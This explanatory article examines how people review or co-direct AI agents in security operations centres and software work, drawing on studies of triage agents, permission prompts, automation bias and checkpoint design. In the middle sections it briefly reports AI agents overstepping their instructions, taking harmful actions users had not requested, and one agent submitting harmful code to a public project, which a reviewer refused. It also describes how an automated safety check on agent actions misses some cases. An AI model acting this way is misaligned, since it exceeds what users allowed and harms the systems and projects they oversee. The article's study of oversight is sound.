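# Human Intervention in Automated Security Workflows: Reviewing Outputs and Co-directing Analysis

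## Automated security work and the roles people play in it

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for signs of attack and responds when it finds them. Most of its work starts with alerts, which are individual warnings from detection tools. SOCs receive far more alerts than their staff can read, so they automated parts of the job long ago. Many now also use AI agents, which choose and carry out steps with tools, such as searching logs. In *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, Kelly (2026) describes AI as fast becoming a mainstay of these teams, though trust in it is lagging behind.

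Some people who work with an automated security agent read its finished report and accept, edit or reject it. Others help decide what it examines. These roles give people very different power over the outcome, even though they can look alike on an organisation chart.

### One alert, from detection to closing report

Automated security work begins with detection. Programs on laptops, servers and network links compare activity with a set of rules and raise an alert when something matches. A central system, the SIEM (security information and event management), collects the alerts and the logs behind them. Rule writers aim for broad coverage, so the rules also flag a lot of legitimate activity. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security operations center (SOC) in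 which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack.

The alerts then enter a queue, where conventional automation does three things. Filters, often classifiers trained on analysts' past decisions, remove alerts that are very probably harmless. Ranking models order the rest by severity and by facts such as the importance of the machine or the habits of the user. Correlation tools group related alerts into one incident, so that a stolen password and a strange file transfer appear as a single case. Even a filter that removed 99% of the harmless alerts in the example above would leave about 200 of them beside the two real ones. It might also discard a real one, and Ndichu and colleagues put the usual tolerance in production at under 2% of true attacks. Language models can also explain why a filter dropped an alert or how the alerts in an incident fit together.

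Triage means deciding whether an alert is harmless, needs more work or must go to someone more senior. First-line ("tier 1") analysts do this, tier 2 investigates what they escalate, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for hidden attackers. Wrongly closing an alert is more serious than escalating one needlessly. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a needless escalation wastes an analyst's time, while a closed alert may never get another look.

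Commercial agents already close alerts themselves. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts when an alert of a supported type appears. If it finds a false alarm, it records that classification and resolves the alert, but if it finds an attack, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. Analysts can filter the queue for the agent's cases and read its reasoning, but the agent doesn't wait for their review before closing an alert. By default, analysts therefore see the cases the agent found malicious but have to search for the ones it dismissed.

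Agents differ most from older tools in investigation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on about fourteen months of fieldwork in a university SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. A typical ticket involved a suspicious outside address. The analyst looked up the address in reputation services, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, matched that machine's temporary network address to a device, and matched the device to its owner. Each query depended on the previous result, and analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs.

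Conventional automation follows a procedure that its designers fixed in advance. It can score events or trace causes, but unlike an agent, it does not determine what else to fetch when the evidence falls short. The researchers' agent ran the whole chain of lookups, choosing each from a fixed set of read-only functions. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) tests an intermediate design, in which language models choose log queries and interpret the results inside a partly fixed pipeline.

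Letting agents choose their own searches introduces new errors. Tsegai and colleagues gave five common agent designs 1,247 alerts from a replayed four-day attack, and every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. Much of this came from searches that returned nothing. When that happened, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result shows only that one query found nothing. The researchers then built a system that demands stronger evidence before a dismissal and has a separate agent challenge the proposed decision. With the same underlying model, it missed 3.1% of the attack-related alerts. All the alerts came from one recorded scenario, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts concerned two kinds of web scanning, so the percentages will not transfer to other SOCs. The comparison does suggest that how an investigation is organised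 can matter as much as the model used.

The investigation ends with a verdict of harmless, uncertain or malicious. The right verdict often depends on local knowledge. The agent at the university kept returning "uncertain" on alerts about a tunnelling service, which lets someone reach a private machine from the internet. Analysts closed fifteen of these alerts as harmless because they knew something the agent's tools couldn't tell it, that students on that network run their own devices and routinely set up tunnels.

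A malicious verdict leads to a response action, a step that changes a system, such as disabling an account or isolating a computer. SOCs have long scripted these steps in playbooks. Some platforms now connect AI triage to the scripts, so the AI system closes, escalates or contains a case depending on its confidence. How much freedom to give an AI system over response actions is a separate design question.

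The closing report comes last and records the evidence and the decision. Agents can draft it, but at the university the analysts still filed it under their own names and were accountable for the decision.

### The search for software flaws

Security teams also use automation to find flaws in software before attackers do. This workflow starts from a program instead of an alert. A common tool is the fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. A person or another program then sorts the crashes by whether an attacker could exploit them, and the team repairs the flaws.

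*Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Stagefright, a set of serious flaws in Android's multimedia library. An analyst chose the starting inputs and launched the fuzzer. The analyst then collected and fixed the flaws it found, so that the next round would reach deeper ones, and started again.

The two workflows share little technically. They do raise the same question about people, and the flaw-finding literature has a vocabulary for it.

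### Three roles and their notation

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues adopt an existing division of joint human and machine work into three roles. Organising means tracking progress, deciding what needs doing and creating the tasks. Producing, which they call "innovation", means carrying out the tasks. Selecting means collecting the results and judging which to accept. They illustrate the roles with the Manhattan Project, where a panel of scientists set the calculations, human "computers" worked through them, and the scientists judged the answers.

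Three letters show whether a human (H) or a computer (C) does the organising, producing and selecting, in that order. The Stagefright search was HCH because a person set up the work, a machine did it, and a person dealt with the results. The Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA held for fully autonomous flaw-finding systems, required CCC. Online markets for small paid tasks are usually CHC, with software handing out the tasks and collecting the answers. A bar marks a role that humans and computers share. The system that Shoshitaishvili and colleagues built is C(H|C)C because software runs the search and calls on people for help with individual tasks when it gets stuck.

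People do real work in a C(H|C)C system, and that work may well improve the result, but they don't steer the system because they decide neither what it examines nor which findings count.

The notation extends easily to the security operations center (SOC). An agent that chooses its own searches, runs them and gives an analyst a report to approve is a CCH system. If the analyst also helps decide which searches to run first, the system is (H|C)CH.

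### Reviewing and co-directing

Reviewing outputs means holding only the selecting role, in which a person accepts, edits or rejects the result after the machine has finished its analysis. A person who co-directs analysis shares the organising role, helping to decide what the system examines, in what order, by which method and when it stops. Co-directors usually judge the result as well, so the two differ in the first letter of the notation.

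A person's role depends on the step they are doing, so it can change within a single case. An analyst who opens an incident that Microsoft's triage agent has marked malicious starts by reviewing the agent's verdict. When the analyst then plans the next stage of the investigation, they take over the organising role.

A co-director can guide the agent without watching it constantly. The analysts at the university could edit the agent's standing instructions, including the order in which it tried its tools and the conditions for dropping a line of inquiry. An analyst who writes such an instruction helps to organise every later investigation that uses it. The analysts could also step into a single case to add context or ask for further searches.

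A chat window is weaker evidence of co-direction because analysts can also use it only to review. Alongside its triage agent, Microsoft offers an investigation agent that analysts can chat with to ask questions and explore hypotheses. Asking why the agent reached its verdict is still review, while asking it to go back to the logs for something it had not examined is co-direction.

The research literature uses related terms. Ndichu and colleagues sort systems into automation, which runs by itself; augmentation, which supports analysts but leaves the decision to them; and collaboration, in which human and machine adapt to each other. They classified nearly all the published work as automation or augmentation, though no second team checked their coding. An augmentation system may still select all the evidence an analyst uses, so leaving the decision to the analyst does not guarantee human control.

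Reviewers are often warned about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a danger because the machine raised no warning. Vigilance is at best a partial remedy. When an agent chooses the searches, its report may omit the contradicting evidence, so an analyst who reads every line with an open mind can still approve a wrong verdict.

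### In the loop and on the loop

The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" appear in almost every discussion of human oversight. The distinction is clearest in the debate over autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human *in* the loop cannot act until a person starts the action, whereas one with a human *on* the loop acts by itself, but a person can abort the action.

"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe when a machine may proceed without a person's consent, but not what that person decides. An analyst who must click "approve" before an agent closes an alert is in the loop, and may hold no more than the selecting role. An analyst who watches an investigation as it runs, without having to approve anything, is on the loop. That analyst might only be able to stop the agent, or might be able to send it to a different set of logs, which is co-direction. A person on the loop can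 therefore have more influence over an investigation than a person in the loop. A policy that requires "a human in the loop" requires that person's consent but doesn't specify their role.

### A working test of meaningful intervention

To judge an actual arrangement, something more concrete than a label helps. The following test is this reference's own. A person's input is a meaningful intervention if:

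1. it comes before the choice in question is fixed;
2. it rests on information beyond the machine's own account of the case;
3. it can redirect the work, as well as accept or reject it;
4. it alters later steps.

Whether an intervention meets the first condition depends on which choice is in question. Approval of a finished report comes before the alert closes, but after the agent has chosen what to examine. For the second, the outside information might be a log that the analyst opened independently, a phone call, or familiarity with the organisation. The third depends on the interface and permissions. The fourth can be checked against the record of what the agent did. If the agent acknowledges an instruction and then runs the searches it would have run anyway, the intervention does not meet the condition.

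The feedback function in Microsoft's triage agent covers only email alerts. An analyst can change the agent's classification and explain why, and an authorised user can then store the explanation as a lesson for similar alerts. This fails the first condition for the current alert, because the agent has already given its verdict. It does better for future alerts, because the lesson is in place before those verdicts, can carry local knowledge, and can change them. However, the lesson supplies supporting evidence for one of two labels and does not tell the agent where to look.

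The test may be too strict in one respect. A bare veto fails the third condition, even though a veto that stops a system from disabling the wrong account is clearly useful. A team that only wants a way to stop the system can reasonably settle for a veto. An intervention can also pass the test and still be wrong, as when people redirect an investigation into a dead end.

### The forwarding rule, handled both ways

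In a hypothetical case, a finance employee appears to sign in from a country where the account has no history. Twenty minutes later, a new mailbox rule begins forwarding some of the employee's incoming mail to another address. The SIEM groups the two alerts into one incident, and an agent picks it up.

According to Microsoft's *Alert classification for suspicious inbox forwarding rules*, attackers who get into a mailbox often add a rule that forwards mail to their own address, sometimes only messages containing words such as "invoice". Ordinary users also often set up forwarding rules, so analysts following the guidance check whether the destination belongs to the company or the same user, which words the rule filters on, and whether the sign-in's location and internet provider are normal for that user.

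Suppose first that the analyst is a reviewer. The agent starts with the sign-in. It searches for failed login attempts from the same network address and for earlier alerts on the account, and finds neither. It does find that the employee worked from abroad twice last year. In its report, the agent labels the sign-in "travel, harmless" and mentions the new rule in the last paragraph as a routine change to mailbox settings. Every fact in the report is accurate. The analyst sees nothing to object to and approves it, and the rule keeps forwarding invoices.

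Now suppose the analyst is a co-director and sees the agent's plan before the searches begin. The analyst spoke to the employee at the office that morning, and so tells the agent that the employee is not travelling and that it should examine the forwarding rule first. The agent finds that the rule forwards messages containing "invoice" or "payment" to an outside address with no connection to the employee. It then searches for other mailboxes that forward to the same address and finds one. The verdict is malicious, and the incident now covers two accounts.

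The response also changes. Microsoft recommends disabling the rule, resetting the user's credentials and looking for other activity by the same account and from the same network address. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, also recommends a full audit of the account's logs in *Identify and Remove Suspicious Email Forwarding Rules*, because intruders often leave themselves more than one way back in. In the first version, the case is closed without any of these steps.

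The co-director's input meets all four conditions. It came before the agent had decided what order to work in, it drew on a conversation that wasn't in any log, it redirected the search, and the later steps followed from it.

The role explains only part of the difference, because the co-director also knew something that the reviewer did not. A reviewer who had met the employee that morning would have rejected the report, and the SOC would have caught the attack later, after a wasted investigation and with more mail gone. A co-director without that knowledge might have approved the agent's plan. The co-director role helps by letting someone who has local knowledge apply it earlier.

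The wording of the instruction also matters. An employee in the office can appear to be abroad if, for example, a VPN routes their traffic through another country. "Examine the rule first" changes the order of the work and leaves the verdict open, so it does little harm if the analyst's suspicion is mistaken. "Treat this as an attack" would have replaced the agent's guess with the analyst's.

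## What people catch and miss when they review finished work

The reviewer in the forwarding-rule case approved a report that was accurate but incomplete. To measure how often reviewers miss errors, someone has to show them work with known errors and count how many they let through. One such experiment comes from software development. Coding agents, which write and run programs, often ask a person for permission before running a command. The person who answers has only the selecting role, like an analyst who approves a closing report.

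### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval did no damage.

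The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that compares a proposed action with what the user asked for, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked, and they refused only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. This matters for any team that plans to have a person review what an automated filter lets through.

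Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people and don't show whether any one person grew careless. The automated check's block rate stayed flat.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the disk, which may well have made them less careful. Each decision also concerned a single command, whereas a security investigation involves a series of searches and a judgement about what the results mean together. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since the same article announces that the automated check will replace most prompts by default. The check does worse on less obvious cases. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier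 Anthropic post, reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions under the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

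The experiment is good evidence that the review of routine prompts can fail almost completely, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how many errors a SOC analyst would miss.

### Prompts and plans

According to the same article, Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This difference alone doesn't show that people judge plans better than commands, or that a team should move its reviewers to the planning stage.

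The figures don't establish that, because a rejection rate measures how often people refuse, not how often they are right to. If 3% of commands were harmful, a reviewer who rejected 3% could have caught every harmful command or refused only harmless ones. A user might send back a workable plan because they prefer another design, or because reading it made them realise they had asked for the wrong thing. Plans also come up less often than commands and contain more for a user to disagree with.

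*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an agent's plans. The study gave 248 participants an agent that planned and carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. Among participants who saw the plans unedited, 81% to 97% trusted each sound plan, but only 3% to 21% distrusted each flawed one.

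Some of the flawed plans still produced the right outcome, so trusting them was not always a mistake. Trust was more clearly a mistake in the currency task, where the plan put two transactions into one step, the agent could perform only one action per step, and the unedited plan never succeeded. Only 11% of one group and 20% of another distrusted it. Other participants, who could edit the plans, raised the success rate on this task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but their edits made the three sound plans slightly worse on average.

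The participants were crowd workers using an old model, GPT-3.5, and the flaw in the currency plan was that it broke a formatting rule they had just learned. An analyst reading a plan for investigating a familiar network has more knowledge to judge it with. The 39% figure does suggest that people still read plans before they answer.

### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. *APOLLO* (2024), a paper about a tool that detects phishing emails, summarises evidence that people pay less and less attention to a warning they see in both risky and harmless situations, and that warnings that change their appearance resist habituation. Permission prompts are close to the worst case because they look alike and are nearly always harmless. Many people eventually stop answering them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either bypassed permissions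 or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem much less likely to approve an agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more prompts, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

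People reported these habits themselves, and approval is only part of supervision. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted their agents more often.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Permission prompts often lack that detail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports about agents and files in its analysis, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that did not show what a command would do. Closer attention would have helped little in the second group, because reviewers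 lacked the information to decide.

### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) demonstrated it in a security task in *Hacking The Human*. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The experiment was small, with 30 undergraduates according to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), and a participant at the 1% rate would have seen only three attacks.

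Sawyer and Hancock infer a "prevalence paradox" from this: as automation stops more attacks, people become worse at spotting the ones that remain. The same reasoning applies to someone reviewing an AI agent's verdicts, because wrong verdicts become rarer as the agent improves. The reviewer will probably catch a smaller fraction of the errors, even though fewer may get through in total.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (their criterion rose by a standardised difference of 1.80, which is very large), but their ability to tell targets from other objects (their sensitivity) did not change significantly. People searching X-rayed baggage also look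 at fewer objects when targets are rare and decide sooner that a bag is clear, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

The effect was not significantly smaller in professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than in novices, so senior analysts may not be immune. It was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, which mostly meant hearing that there had been no target. Analysts rarely get such prompt feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the problem in a SOC. Smaller studies also found larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and none of this research involved reading an investigation report.

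scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* offers a rough contrast with the Anthropic experiment. It analyses about 409,000 decisions by players of a browser game, who approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. The players knew they were looking for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. They missed one in three threats, while Anthropic's testers missed more than six in seven. The game's author says this was not an academic study. The commands and conditions also differed too much to attribute the whole gap to how common threats were. The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands, and only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

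### Automation bias

A reviewer may pay close attention and still defer to the machine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that researchers call acting on wrong advice "commission" and overlooking an unflagged problem "omission". Most of the recent experiments measure commission because it is easier to count.

How often people follow wrong advice from an AI system varies a good deal. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate. They changed their answer to match the AI system's in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of those cases they corrected an error, and in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement. That rate would be higher if it counted only the assessments in which the advice was wrong. Time pressure did not change how often the experts abandoned a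 correct judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. The West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following the AI system's advice when it was wrong on an easy case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of this bias towards AI advice appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

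What people catch also depends on the type of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. There were only ten tables, so each rate rests on very few items. The rarity of errors cannot explain the misses, because four of the seven suggestions used for scoring were wrong.

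If the pattern holds in security work, a reviewer will notice a mistyped network address in a report much more often than a wrong inference from a correct address. Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

There is less evidence about security analysts. The practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked overreliance on language models as a greater concern than hallucinations (invented facts). The paper proposes a future experiment in which junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help.

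### Reports that show one side

An accurate report can still steer a reviewer's attention, as it did in the forwarding-rule case. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) measured a similar effect in 29 professional developers, who reviewed code either from scratch or starting from a review they believed an AI model had written. On average, they kept 89% of the issues in the AI model's reviews. They also focused on the parts of the code that those reviews highlighted, potentially at the expense of the rest.

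An explanation from an AI system may not help people judge its output. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who received a neutral explanation followed the system's predictions more often than people who saw only the prediction, but they were no more accurate. Explanations usually support the answer the system has already given. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a system for investigating intrusion alerts, instead shows analysts the evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending one.

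*Trusting the Tool* reviews research which found that explanations reduce overreliance when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. In a security report, an analyst can quickly confirm that a log entry exists and contains what the agent quoted. But to find out whether the agent should have searched a different log, the analyst has to redo much of the investigation. Review is therefore better suited to catching false statements than omissions.

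### What a catch rate means for a queue

Suppose an agent closes 1,000 alerts and gets 20 (2%) of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors will find about three and approve the other 17. Reviewing all 1,000 reports lowers the error rate among approved results only from 2% to about 1.7%. If the reviewer also wrongly rejects 1% of the 980 correct results, about ten of them go back for more work along with the three errors.

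The table applies some of the rates above to the same 20 errors. It is an illustration, not a forecast, because catch rates from one task do not carry over to another.

| Where the catch rate comes from | Catch rate | Errors found | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts (Anthropic) | about 5% | 1 | 19 |
| Dangerous commands, all testers (Anthropic) | 13.6% | 3 | 17 |
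| Errors that require knowledge of the rules (Beck and colleagues) | 31% | 6 | 14 |
| Spelling errors (Beck and colleagues) | 82% | 16 | 4 |

A team that wants to know how often its own reviewers catch errors has to measure it, for example by deliberately placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the workflow.

### When review is worth having

Reviewing finished work requires no change to the agent, and a reviewer can spend seconds on a case where a co-director might spend minutes. Review also makes a named person responsible for the result. This is useful even when that person catches few mistakes, because a customer or colleague knows whom to ask about a closed case.

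Human review sometimes works. During a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent submitted harmful code to a public software project, and a human reviewer refused it, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

Review works best when the reviewer knows something the machine's account leaves out. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not had experts doing tasks that fitted their real work. Many of the others used online workers with no stake in the outcome or knowledge of the subject. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did their usual job. Banstola and colleagues report that an analyst at the university SOC exposed an invented domain name in one of the agent's drafts by asking where it had come from.

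Experts are also subject to the prevalence effect, so the number of cases a reviewer sees matters too. People missed 86% of dangerous commands in one experiment, but Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. An engineer who gets a few such requests a week and knows what each server does is in a much better position to refuse one than a tester on the fiftieth prompt of a session.

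## Choosing where in a workflow a person should intervene

An agent that investigates an alert makes many choices before it writes its report. A team can't check them all, so someone has to decide which few to send to a person.

### Five decisions and three questions

Most investigations involve five kinds of decision: which accounts, machines and dates to cover (scope), which explanations to test (hypotheses), which logs and tools to use (evidence sources), what a finding means (interpretation), and whether the evidence is good enough for a verdict (stopping).

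To find intervention points, a designer can take a sample of closed cases, mark where the agent made each decision, and ask:

1. What does a person know here that the machine lacks?
2. If the decision is wrong, how much of the later work is wrong with it?
3. What does it cost to interrupt someone, including the time the case spends waiting?

For the forwarding-rule incident, the answers might look like this:

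| Decision | What a person may know | How far an error spreads | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The employee is in the office, and two colleagues handle the same invoices | To every later search | Low: there is little to read yet |
| Hypotheses | The finance team received a fake invoice last week | To the searches that test them | Low |
| Evidence sources | The mail log has had gaps since a recent migration | To findings that rest on that log | Low, for someone who knows the systems |
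| Interpretation | The outside address belongs to the company's accountant | To conclusions that rest on that finding | Moderate: the person must read the finding in context |
| Stopping | A similar intruder came back last year | To the verdict | High: the person must read the whole case |

Scope is a good intervention point here because a person can supply the missing fact in a sentence, and an error would affect every later step. The best point varies by alert. For the tunnelling alerts at the university SOC, analysts contributed mostly to interpretation because they knew that students set up tunnels. Even an important decision is a poor intervention point if the person knows nothing that the machine lacks.

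People can also influence the choice of evidence without an interruption. *ContextBuddy* learns from analysts' past choices which context to examine for an alert. In a study of 13 non-experts, it improved classification accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time they needed by 24%. Experienced analysts may gain less, since they already know where to look.

The five decisions don't always come in order. For example, if the agent finds a second mailbox that forwards to the same address, it has to decide on the scope again. A person should therefore check the scope at the start and whenever the agent widens or narrows the case. Response actions need separate approval rules.

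### Why early errors are hard to see

Suppose an agent decides that a case concerns one mailbox, but a second is also compromised. The agent searches the first mailbox's logs thoroughly and correctly reports that it found nothing else. The report doesn't mention the second mailbox, even as an open question. Further searches don't help because they cover only the first mailbox, and each accurate finding makes the report look more thorough. A reviewer can more easily spot a wrong interpretation because the report usually shows it next to the evidence.

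Early errors also become more expensive to correct. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this as commitment. If *C(t)* is the share of an agent's actions up to time *t* that depended on the missing information, the value of supplying it then is at most

*V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))*

where *V(0)* is its value at the start. The formula treats those actions as impossible to undo. That is too strict for most security investigations, since an agent can usually run a log search again. It can't recover the time, though, and an intruder may have used it.

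The researchers measured the effect by removing one piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplying it at a set point in the agent's work. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on one set of tool-use tasks.

| When the agent received the information | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
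| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so "10% of the way through" means after the first action or two. Telling the agent its goal at that point raised the success rate by 38 percentage points, but waiting until 30% of the way through reduced the gain to 10 points.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the data source keeps its value until about halfway through a task. The results for these tasks support that only weakly, because the gain fell from 13 points to 3 between the 10% and 30% marks. By contrast, learning of a missing rule helped even late in the task. On a set of code-repair tasks, agents that learned of a rule 90% of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for agents that never learned of it.

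The samples were small, the models date from 2025, and none of the three task sets consisted of alert investigations. The information was also always correct, whereas an analyst's advice is sometimes wrong. The experiment still supports putting a scope check before the first searches, since the scope of an investigation resembles the goal of a task. A rule such as "don't run heavy queries on the payroll server" can probably come later.

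### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when

*probability of an error × chance that the check corrects it × loss avoided > cost of the check*

In a hypothetical example, an agent chooses the wrong scope in 5% of investigations, and each wrong scope wastes 120 minutes. A 2-minute check at the start corrects 60% of these errors. It saves an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × 120 = 3.6 minutes per investigation, for a net gain of 1.6 minutes. A 15-minute check at the end corrects 30% of them. It saves an average of 0.05 × 0.30 × 120 = 1.8 minutes, for a net loss of 13.2 minutes.

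The 1.8 minutes overstate the late check's benefit, because some of the 120 minutes have already been spent by then. Counting scope errors alone, the late check would save as much time as it takes only if the agent chose the wrong scope in about 42% of cases, compared with about 3% for the early check. A final review may still be worthwhile for the other errors it catches, or because it makes someone responsible for the result.

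The late check becomes worthwhile when a wrong scope causes larger losses. If the error lets an intruder stay and the clean-up takes 1,200 minutes, the late check saves 18 minutes per case and takes only 15. A team that already has the early check would still be better off without the late one, because only 2% of cases would have the wrong scope and the late check would save just 7.2 minutes per case. This assumes that the late check catches the remaining errors as easily as it caught the others.

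The rule also leaves out harmful corrections. If the person at the early check changes a correct scope to a wrong one in 2% of the cases where the agent was right, this adds 0.95 × 0.02 × 120 = 2.28 minutes per case, which is more than the gain of 1.6 minutes. A quick check by someone who doesn't know the network can therefore be worse than no check.

Research on when agents should ask questions uses the same comparison. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built agents that weigh the expected gain from an answer against the effort the user needs to give it. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, these agents did at least as well as those using the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask.

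The burden of a check is easy to underestimate. *LHAW* (2026), which studies long tasks with incomplete instructions, lists three drawbacks of asking a question: the person has to switch attention, the work may stop until they answer, and too many questions erode their confidence in the agent. In the constructed case, a 2-minute check is no longer worthwhile if the person needs another 5 minutes to recover from the interruption, for a total of 7 minutes.

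An agent can lose less time to waiting if it does other work in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search for a missing fact, ask a person for it, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because it can keep working until the person answers. For example, an investigation agent could ask about scope at once and look up the reputation of an outside address while it waits.

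### Checkpoints, questions and interruptions

A team also has to decide what triggers an intervention. A fixed checkpoint stops every case at the same point, such as before the first search. It can catch errors that neither the agent nor the analyst suspected, but people have to respond even when nothing is wrong, and they may pay less attention to it over time.

An agent that stops to ask takes up less of people's time, but it can only ask about problems it detects. Suppose the agent in the constructed case asks about scope in 10% of investigations, and these include half of the wrong scopes. Over 1,000 cases:

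| Trigger | Minutes spent on checks | Wrong scopes corrected | Wrong scopes left | Net minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checkpoint | 2,000 | 30 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Agent asks | 200 | 15 | 35 | 1,600 |

The agent that asks and the checkpoint save the same amount of time. A SOC short of analysts would prefer the agent that asks, while one mainly concerned about missing an attack would prefer the checkpoint. The result depends heavily on how well the agent's uncertainty matches its errors. When Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions at any time, one asked in 52% of sessions, another in 23% and the third never. The two that asked did so 43% and 50% of the way through on average, which is late for a question about the goal.

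A person can also interrupt the agent to catch an error it was confident about or to add knowledge it had no reason to request. But someone has to be watching and has to see enough of the work to notice the problem. Watching takes time even when it leads to no interruption.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has data on how people supervise Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

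Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy: new users approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Everyone also starts on manual approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting. People who dislike the tool probably leave before they reach 750 sessions. The data also don't show whether the interruptions improved the work.

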